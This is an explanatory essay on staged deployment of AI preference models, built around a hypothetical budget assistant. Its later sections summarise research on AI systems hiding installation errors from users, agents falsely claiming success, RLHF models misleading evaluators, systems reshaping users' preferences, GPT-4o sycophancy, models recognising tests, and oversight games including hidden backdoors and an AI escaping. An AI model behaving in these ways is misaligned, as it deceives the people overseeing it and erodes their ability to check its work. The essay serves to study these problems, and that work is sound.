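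An unchanged system under unchanged conditions has better odds than this, because each pass raises its chance of passing the next test. If it has a 92% chance of being fault-free, it has at least a 92% chance of passing every test, however many there are. The tests all depend on the same doubt, which the early passes help to resolve. The 60% figure applies when each rung adds a new 5% doubt that earlier passes could not have resolved. A ladder is closer to this case, since rung 3 introduces city budgets and rung 4 introduces borrowing.

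The same arithmetic applies to operators who want to skip 99 steps. If they are 95% confident in each of the hundred steps, they can be only 0.6% confident that all would have gone well. The last step may well be safer than that, since it could succeed even if some of the skipped ones would have failed, but the operators would need another argument for thinking so.

### When the system is a preference model

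The derivation assumes that q stays constant, which requires that neither the system nor its use changes and that future demands come from the same distribution as past ones. Bishop and colleagues give the example of driving only in summer, which is a poor sample for predicting winter risk. They expect their assumptions to hold for machines such as a self-driving truck in a mine, but only for the short periods between updates in consumer vehicles that receive frequent software updates. A deployment ladder breaks both assumptions by design, because it retrains the model at every rung and then moves it to new conditions.

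Whether a model is fault-free also depends on the conditions. The linear preference model from the earlier example goes wrong only when a family has more than €10,000 in the bank, so q could be zero for poorer families and well above zero for richer ones. Being almost certain that q is zero for poorer families would not justify a high P for richer ones.

A high P is also hard to justify for a large reward model. Bishop and colleagues do not expect a substantial chance of zero faults in complex systems that rely on machine learning. One alternative is to claim, with some confidence, that q is below a small positive limit. But the conservative calculation can then never give a result better than that limit. If the limit is one in 1,000, the result will be no better than that even after a billion clean demands.

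Another option is to make the claim about a simple safety mechanism. A lock that blocks any payment above €200 is simple enough to check thoroughly, and an assessor could reasonably give it a high P. The resulting confidence would cover large unauthorised payments, but not whether the assistant is right about what the family wants.

#### Records that look longer than they are

The 6,000 household-months are also weaker evidence than they seem. All 500 households lived through the same year, with the same interest rates and job market, so their clean months are not independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate the worst-case confidence when an assessor has some doubt about independence. It rises at first as the clean record grows, then falls, and goes to zero in the limit. This is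 because a persistent stretch of easy conditions, which the assessor has not ruled out, explains a very long clean run better than a system that is merely good enough does.

This is a worst-case result, and the fall comes much later when the assessor is nearly certain of independence. It is still a reason to count years and economic conditions as well as households.

After a failure, an assessor can regain confidence too soon if the record doesn't say what kind of failure it was. In the same paper, a vehicle's safety monitor can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose one failure occurs after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who takes its type into account may need around 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain the earlier confidence. An assessor who records only that "a failure" occurred needs about a thousandth as many, and would wrongly think this cautious.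 A good monitor might almost never make that kind of error, so a single instance can count heavily against it. The equivalent for the budget assistant would be a complaints log that doesn't distinguish a missed rent payment from an unwanted restaurant booking.

In the simplest version of bootstrapping, one mishap removes all confidence because it proves that the system had a fault. Bishop and colleagues accept this for early operation, when a serious accident would be a strong warning anyway. A staged deployment can use such a strict rule only if it distinguishes mishaps from wrong predictions. Amin and colleagues' results on learning from corrections imply that a system learning someone's preferences will often be wrong about them, so a rule that allowed no wrong predictions would stop every staged deployment. Operators can still require that no wrong prediction lead to serious harm. After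 a mishap they would normally retrain the system, but Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may only make its failure rate fluctuate, without lasting improvement.

### Carrying evidence across a change

The old record is still useful at each new step, since a company that has run its vehicles safely in one city has learned something about the next. Researchers have therefore tried to connect the two records through an explicit belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. The assessor assigns this belief a probability, φ, and conservative Bayesian inference then assumes the worst case consistent with that probability.

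Zhao and colleagues apply this to a vehicle that moves from city A to city B after driving 69 million miles without a death, the distance that gave the 90% assessor enough confidence in city A. They ask how many miles the vehicle must then drive in city B without a death to support the same conclusion there.

| Belief that B is no worse than A (φ) | Miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
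| 80% | About 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the required driving. The last row looks paradoxical because city B requires more than twice as many miles as city A, even though the vehicle has already done well in A and will probably be at least as safe in B.

This is because the assessor starts with less confidence about B. The assessor was 90% sure that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than human drivers in A, but confidence about B depends on both that belief and an 80% belief that B is no worse. In the worst case, the 10% and 20% doubts do not overlap, which leaves 70% confidence. Starting from 70% with no miles in A, the same formula requires about 194 million miles in B, so the record from A saves only about 20 million.

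#### What could justify the belief

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives several reasons to believe that a new system or setting is no worse than the old one. One of the strongest is an added safety device that can only prevent failures, because the new system then fails only in cases where the old one would have. Another is a stressful test environment, in which difficult cases are more common than in real use. Removing known defects also counts, but fixes sometimes introduce new ones, so φ should reflect how often similar fixes have made things worse.

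For a preference model, retraining resembles the last of these. One version of Meta's Llama 2 lost some of its ability to write rhyming poems, which suggests that φ should be well below 100%. A move to new conditions is usually harder to justify. A ladder starts with familiar, easy conditions and climbs towards unfamiliar, difficult ones, which is the reverse of a stressful test followed by easier use. The unfamiliarity and difficulty that lead operators to call a rung higher are also reasons to doubt that it is no worse.

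A clean record would better support expanding the deployment if developers tested difficult cases first. For example, they could start with households in debt, while the family still approves every payment, and move to ordinary households later. Success with the difficult households would then be a reason to trust the model with ordinary ones. This approach does not work for the step from households to a city, because no household budget is a harder version of a city's.

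#### When more old evidence stops helping

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a small numerical example. A vehicle has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. The assessor wants to support the claim that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because dangerous conditions make up 9% of scenarios in summer and 14% in winter.

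Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate a confidence of 0.844 from 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off. Those winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 summer ones. The researchers attribute the ceiling to the assessor's prior beliefs and the thresholds, so a longer winter record alone cannot raise it.

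Even these figures seem too favourable. The paper omits its proof, and the following set of beliefs satisfies all the constraints it states:

| Prior probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter |
| 0.1 | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |

Starting from these beliefs, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence of 0.83 after 200 clean summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 0.85, but adding 10,000 instead lowers it to 0.76, and adding 30,000 lowers it to 0.29. A vehicle that fails once in 10,000 winter scenarios has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, so a record that long favours the second row, where the vehicle is perfect in winter and unacceptable in summer.

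The stated beliefs allow the second row, though few assessors would take it seriously. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in their model of two cities and describe it as "too good to be true". In similar calculations by Salako and colleagues, with φ at 95%, the old record is most useful at around 500 million miles. As the old record grows past that point, the miles needed in the new setting eventually increase without limit.

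An assessor can avoid the fall in confidence by supplying evidence that a system that is excellent in the old setting is unlikely to be bad in the new one. For vehicles, the fact that the same brakes and sensors work in both seasons is some evidence of this. A preference model is more plausibly excellent in the old setting and bad in the new one, because a model that fits household budgets very closely may do so partly by using rules that apply only to households.

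Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the vehicle fixed and leave changes to the system for future work. Zhao and colleagues apply their formula either to a new city or to a new software version. Gradual deployment changes both the model and its conditions at every step, so φ has to cover the retraining and the new conditions together. If the operators are 95% sure about each, in the worst case they can be only 90% sure about both, and they have to make the argument again at the next step.

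### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects this approach as a way of showing that a system is safe. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that bootstrapping on test exposure alone puts road users at undue risk. He objects on the same grounds to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to phased deployments that companies use to justify software updates. In his slides for the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will".

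An earlier paper, Koopman and Wagner's *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), helps to explain his concern. It describes a hypothetical developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving, used for simulations, and 10 million miles of road tests. There may be many kinds of event that each happen about once in 100 million miles, and many of these will be missing from both. If there are 1,000 kinds, the recorded data will lack about 370 of them, and a large fleet will meet one of those 370 about every 270,000 miles. Unusual family circumstances probably follow a similar pattern. Hardly any households are caring for a relative with dementia while going through a bankruptcy, but a great many are dealing with something equally uncommon.

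The people who meet these events first bear the risk of the test, and other road users never agreed to take part. Even 95% confidence leaves up to a 5% chance of a mishap within the horizon. How acceptable that is depends on how bad the mishap would be, and the objection to imposing this risk is strongest when the harm is irreversible.

#### Testing the argument

Koopman instead proposes bootstrapping on the safety case, which *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Koopman and Wagner recommend linking this argument to safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation. Some count accidents, and others track near misses and similar early signs. The developer investigates and fixes the causes of a near miss without waiting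 for anyone to get hurt.

For the budget assistant, one step of the argument might be that the model treats savings accurately for every family it serves, because none has more than €10,000 in the bank. The indicator for this step is the largest balance among the families. When a balance reaches €9,000, the operators know that this step may soon no longer hold, even though the record is still clean. A count of passes would have given no warning until a family complained.

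This method catches a failed assumption only if somebody wrote the assumption down, and it depends on knowing the environment in advance. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) questions whether the standard definition of a safety case still works for autonomous systems, since their environments change and nobody can fully specify them. Deploying in gradually larger steps changes the environment deliberately, so each step would need a new safety case.

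#### What Bishop and colleagues can reply

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have a good answer to part of the objection. Their method requires a value for P before the first vehicle is deployed, so a clean record alone is not sufficient, and it shows how little the record adds over long distances. Companies will start with small numbers of vehicles in any case, and a formula that limits how fast the fleet may grow is better than an executive's intuition. Koopman and Wagner accept small pilot deployments if the developer already has good reason to expect them to be safe.

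The reply can also go on the offensive, since safety cases are sometimes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as systems whose prior assessments proved badly mistaken. They consider a safety case that claims a failure probability of at most one in a billion per demand. If the claim has a 99% chance of being right, and the probability could be as high as one in 1,000 if it is wrong, the overall bound is

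0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−5

which is 10,000 times worse than the claim. Tightening the claim to one in a trillion would leave the bound practically unchanged, because almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument contains a mistake. Clean operation gradually reduces this part of the risk, but slowly. In another of their examples, an assessor who is 80% sure that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000 has to see 1,000 clean demands before accepting even a bound of one in 10,000. They regard cautious deployment as a sensible precaution against errors in the safety case.

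The two positions are therefore closer than Koopman's slides suggest, and they agree on the point that matters most for a far extrapolation. Over a long horizon, confidence is almost equal to P, which has to come from something like a safety case. Koopman's indicators test that argument directly, whereas another clean month hardly changes it.

An assessor can estimate P for a new vehicle partly from history, by checking how many similar systems backed by similar evidence later turned out to have dangerous faults. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of such history. A preference model about to manage its first city has no comparable set of earlier cases.

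## Whether people can still judge the higher steps

A clean record is evidence of safety only if people would have noticed a failure. Retraining worked in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but the judge there was simulated and right by definition. Operators can calculate a safe step size only if they know how wrong a rating can be. On rung 1 of the budget assistant's ladder, a family judges a month it has just lived through. On rung 4, officials judge a ten-year budget that the assistant picked from 100,000 candidates, and most of the consequences are years away.

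Suppose the assistant balances the city's budget by postponing bridge repairs that can't safely wait. Officials might approve the plan for any of four reasons.

| Fault | Why the officials approve | What the next model learns from the approval |
|---|---|---|
| They can't see the facts | The assistant left out the inspection reports | Plans score better without inspection reports |
| They can't understand the facts | The reports are there, but only an engineer could tell that the repairs are urgent | Postponing repairs costs nothing |
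| The presentation persuades them | A confident summary calls the delay "optimised scheduling" | Confident summaries earn points |
| Earlier rungs have changed them | After years of low-repair budgets, they think of closed bridges as normal | The city doesn't much want its bridges |

Each time, the operators record a pass and add the approval to the training data as a correct label. If 73% of officials prefer this plan to an honest one that pays for the repairs, the retrained model scores it about one point above the honest plan, and at the next step the system searches for more plans like the preferred one.

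The faults need different remedies. Attaching the inspection reports helps only with the first fault, and hiring an engineer helps with the second. Neither remedy helps when officials now want something different.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what reinforcement learning from human feedback produces when people see only part of the result. In its simplest example, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the drivers. The user reads only a log. The assistant can add a few characters to its command to suppress error messages, so that the log doesn't show a failed installation.

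| What happened after the drivers were in place | True value | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Two success messages |
| No attempt at CUDA | 1 | One success message |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | One success message and an error |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −4 − r | One success message |

The number r is how much the user dislikes having errors hidden from them. A user who sees a single success message can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If the user thinks a hidden failure has probability p, the log looks worth

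(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r)

A visible failure looks worth −4. Hiding the failure therefore earns a better rating whenever p is below 5/(5 + r).

With r at 1, the threshold is 5/6, so a user who is 80% sure that the assistant is hiding something still rates the silent log at −3.8, slightly above an honest error, and trains the assistant to hide errors. If the installation works half the time, the honest policy is worth 3.5 on average and the hiding policy 3.0, but a user with p at 0.5 would rate the hiding policy at 4.5. A gate that compared the policies by these ratings would record a 1-point improvement when the user had lost half a point.

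A more suspicious user removes this incentive but can create another. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a suspicious user trains the assistant to print long reports that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their model when a given outcome always looks the same to the user. Any wrong policy that the feedback favours makes people overestimate its results more than the best policy would, sacrifices real value to stop people underestimating its results, or does both.

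Developers who try to correct for what the user can't see might not be able to determine the reward, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of how the user interprets every log. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. In four small tests, a learner with the correct model of the user's beliefs found the best policy three times, though one of those was due to luck, according to the paper.

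AI agents already claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks. Depending on the model, the agent claimed success in 13% to 79% of its failures, so anyone who relied on its closing message would have recorded many of them as passes. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently, the share fell to 3%. The idea that checking caused the drop is only the paper's hypothesis, but it is a good reason to show families their bank statements as well as the assistant's summary.

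Without such access, people may also fail to recognise good work. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a small single-author study, ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and tried to tell from the text alone whether AI systems had followed instructions about how to work. The volunteers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, and their majority vote correctly identified none of the 15 compliant responses.

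### Convincing answers to hard questions

Showing people everything helps only if they can work through it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They gave evaluators two kinds of task:

- Reading: 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct, with a model's argument for one of them in front of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens.
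- Programming: ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

The researchers trained two reading models, one with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate the students' habits. They then compared people's verdicts before and after training.

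| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. In the first column, people did worse than chance. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

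The time limit also meant that the evaluators could only search the passage for support, because 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words and takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Their verdicts reflected both a failure to understand the material and a tendency to favor good presentation.

These results are now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect, because they made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues' numbers are therefore a poor guide to how strong the effect is in normal training. But Chandna and colleagues do not question that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, so an operator still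 has reason to measure false approvals separately.

The overall approval rate alone can't reveal false approvals. Suppose half of a system's plans are good, and judges approve 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. If judges start approving 65% of the bad plans and nothing else changes, the overall rate rises to 77.5%. A system whose plans were all bad would then score 65%, the same as the original system did at first.

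Extra judges don't help if the same argument persuades most of them. When each judge independently has a 60% chance of accepting a bad plan, a majority of 101 judges accepts it about 98% of the time. When an argument persuades nearly all the judges, the operators may also mistake their agreement for evidence that the verdict is reliable.

### Judges whom the system has changed

A system can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100. But it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. His ratings add up to zero after two exposures and to more than zero from the third onwards, so a system that maximises their sum has an incentive to keep showing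 him conspiracy theories.

Bob's ratings are sincere throughout. As a believer he could study everything the system did, with no time limit, and still approve. This is a problem for the definition of true preferences, because Bob would endorse opposite policies before and after the exposure, even if he fully understood the outcome both times.

Carroll and colleagues note that retraining at intervals may not help, since Bob will confirm his new preference. If the budget assistant gets families used to debt during rung 2, the families will tell the operators that they don't mind debt. The preference model will predict those answers well, and the assistant will pass.

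The incentive to change a person's preferences tends to grow with the length of the task. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first. They prove that if the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run, a system that maximises ratings over a long enough period will always bring about the change. The budget assistant's tasks lengthen from a month on rung 1 to ten years on rung 4. But very short tasks aren't safe either. Clickbait raises a user's rating immediately, and a system that looks only one step ahead ignores the trust it loses later.

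The paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's ratings should count, such as their original, current or final ratings, or those they would have given without the system. Every rule either rewards some influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing useful.

Operators can at least look for influence. Carroll and colleagues define it relative to how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. On rung 2, the operators could withhold the assistant from a random half of the households and ask both halves the same questions about debt. A difference in the answers would reveal influence. Someone would still have to decide whether that influence was bad, since an assistant that explains compound interest also changes what people want. Rung 4 has only one city, so operators would have no comparison group.

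### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after trials in which users seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about users, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

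The offline tests generally looked good, especially those of the model's behaviour. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the new version.

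The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it wanted. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took around 24 hours.

The approval in the trials was genuine but misleading, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But if Carroll and colleagues are right, it could also reward a system for making people easier to satisfy.

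The episode is encouraging for staged deployment in one respect: within days, wider use exposed a fault that the small trial had missed. But flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. A decision to postpone bridge repairs would not draw complaints within days.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch based on qualitative evidence even when the A/B tests look good. The gate between deployment steps could include the same kind of veto, provided the operators agree beforehand who can use it.

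### Helping the judge

Officials who can't follow a budget can ask for help, including from other AI systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise but are also better critics. AI assistance is enough only if the critics improve at least as fast as the work becomes harder to assess.

One form of assistance is to divide a difficult judgement into easier ones. An official could check the revenue forecast, then the debt payments, then the repair schedule. This helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some parts will still be hard judgements on which experts disagree. Somebody still has to decide how much a 2% risk of closing a bridge matters compared with a new school, which is hardly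 easier than the original judgement.

AI reviewers can also work alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether long descriptions of how carefully a piece of work had been done would make AI reviewers overlook planted errors. They didn't, and in 98.1% of the cases where a reviewer caught an error, it named the right one. But in the main comparison, the descriptions led the reviewers to reject 21 percentage points more of the correct work. The evidence of each error was always visible to the reviewers, so the result does not apply to errors that a system has hidden.

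#### Debate

It is hard to judge an assistant's proposal when no one is arguing against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a judge hears either one adviser, who has to defend the wrong answer half the time, or two debaters who defend opposite answers. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser. In the trials with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes came from the adviser obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to bring up.

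Recent results with human judges are positive but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related topics, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the difference is no evidence of a gain. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

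Cooperation between the advisers may help weaker judges more. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the advisers reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check, and reports that this improves the judge's accuracy by an average of 12.9%. Both arrangements fail if the advisers collude.

To measure accuracy, these experiments need questions with known answers. No answer key exists for what a city's residents would want if they fully understood a ten-year budget. Operators could plant errors in some budgets and count how many the officials catch, with and without help. That would measure how well the officials detect the kinds of error the operators thought of, but it might be a poor measure of how well they detect other kinds. In Wen and colleagues' study, a detector that was nearly perfect on planted faults did little better than chance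 on the errors that arose in training.

### Waiting for the outcome

Another option is for people to judge outcomes instead of proposals. A persuasive summary of a bridge design doesn't affect whether the bridge stands, and a family that has lived with the assistant's budgets for a year knows things it couldn't have learned from reading them. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

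Judging each step by its results is slow. If a city needs ten years of results from each step, ten steps take a century. Operators who start the next step sooner are relying on forecasts of the outcome, and they have to judge those forecasts too. They can shorten the wait for some outcomes by measuring the causes directly. An engineer can find corrosion in a bridge long before the bridge fails, without reading the assistant's plan.

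It is also hard to trace an outcome to a decision. If a bridge closes in year nine, the city may have had two elections and a recession since the decision, and any of these could have contributed. Someone then has to judge how good or bad the results were. People often judge better in hindsight, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a system rewarded only according to the final verdict people give can influence that verdict without penalty, because people's initial objections no longer count.

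### Trusted models as judges

If people can't judge a very strong system, they might judge a slightly weaker one, establish that it is trustworthy, and let it judge the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and estimate how often it would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from misbehaving, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. This scale applies the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and every 400 points of advantage multiply the odds by ten.

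A model's rating in a game is different from its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They fitted lines relating the two. They also estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a system whose general ability is 400 points above the first overseer's, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
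|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates generally fall further for still stronger systems.

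The best number of steps depends on how well overseers do against opponents of their own general ability. Suppose they win 10 times in 11 in such a match, and both sides' game ratings rise point for point with general ability. For a total gap D and n equal steps, all of which must succeed, the formula in the paper becomes

success = [1 + 10^((D/n − 400)/400)]^(−n)

| Gap in general ability | Success in one step | Best number of steps | Success with that number |
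|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 2 | 58% |
| 800 | 9% | 4 | 33% |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 8 | 11% |

Intermediate steps are much better than a single leap, especially across a large gap. But each step adds another chance of failure, so dividing the 800-point gap into eight steps lowers the success rate to 27%. Even with the best number of steps, doubling the gap lowers the probability of success to its square. If overseers have no advantage over opponents of equal ability, a single step is best.

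Operators should look for forms of oversight in which general ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen. In the main debate experiment, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the opponent more, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though they were no better at hiding working backdoors.

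Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for multiple steps by multiplying probabilities, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. But a trusted model may miss the same problems as the model that approved it, much as each classifier in gradual self-training learns its predecessor's mistakes. The researchers also told the opponents to be deceptive, and a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently.

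A verdict on the system is useful only if the system keeps behaving as it did while being judged, whoever the judge is. Models can often recognise a test, and this may change how they behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which frontier models, when asked, distinguished test transcripts from real ones well above chance. It also cites work in which changing a model's awareness of being tested altered its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In some open-weight models, adding or removing explicit statements about being tested had little or no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models are better at recognising tests, and that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model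 seemed to recognise the evaluation. Deploying in steps gives some protection, because each step is a real deployment. However, a system could still learn to distinguish a step where officials approve every line from one where it can sign contracts itself.

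## Learning from deployment and the steps that cannot be undone

People who can't judge a plan in advance can still try it on a small scale and see what happens. This is the argument for learning from deployment, which OpenAI has made company policy. The argument depends on people noticing a mistake while they can still limit and undo the damage.

### The case for iterative deployment

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI describes how it hopes to introduce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wants to deploy less powerful versions first and learn from each one, so that fewer situations allow only "one shot to get it right". This is partly because it thinks planning from theory has a poor record, since most expert predictions have been wrong so far. It also argues that a gradual transition gives people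 and institutions time to adapt and to work out what they want while the stakes are still fairly low.

For a preference model, this means that people may form some of their preferences during the early, smaller deployments. This helps if experience teaches them what they value, but it also gives the system an opportunity to change what they want, which is the danger Carroll and colleagues describe.

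OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for example because releases were accelerating an unsafe race.

Two years later, OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the policy assumes gradual progress. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. Developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI arrived in a sudden jump, today's systems would be useful mainly for practice, and developers would have to treat them with more caution than their abilities seemed to require.

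Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. He thought some of OpenAI's systems could differ too much from their predecessors for this (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi supports iterative deployment for current models, given proper precautions, but he expects later "phase changes" after which the old precautions no longer work or match the threats. He thinks the precautions could well fail at the same time as the damage they were preventing increases, because greater capability can cause both. In his view, iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

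### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI's example of excessive caution was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It initially withheld the full model because it feared malicious use. Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the release and later headed policy research at OpenAI, objected to this example. According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that it had not based any of this caution on an assumption that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump.

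The order of events largely supports him. OpenAI released smaller versions in February and May. The August version had 774 million parameters, about half as many as the full model, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. The full model followed in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals gave them time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. But MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the "staged release" policy only in May, a few months after it had first withheld the code, so the February release came before the policy.

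Between releases, OpenAI learned that it did not control the pace alone. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November other developers had published larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

GPT-2's release steps also differed from those of most later releases. At each step, OpenAI published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could copy them and OpenAI could not take them back. The protection came from starting with weaker models. The forum post *Staged release* notes that the term "staged release" has become vaguer since then. Today it often means giving the same model to a small group before a larger one. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw such a model, which is why thezvi thinks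 closed deployment can responsibly move much faster than open deployment.

Brundage's wider objection was about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI's account of GPT-2 encouraged a rule of continuing to release products unless there is "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Whether caution was worthwhile depends on the odds and stakes at the time of the decision. Nobody could be sure then that GPT-2 would be harmless, so the fact that it turned out to be doesn't refute him.

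### What a trial is worth

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to launch a budget assistant across a city. The launch has a 90% chance of succeeding, which would be worth 100 points. If the assistant has a serious fault, the city loses 1,000 points. The average value of launching directly is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

The launch will probably go well, so the developer has no overwhelming evidence of danger. The rule that worries Brundage would therefore let the launch go ahead, even though doing nothing has a higher expected value, 0. With these stakes, launching directly has a positive expected value only if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 11.

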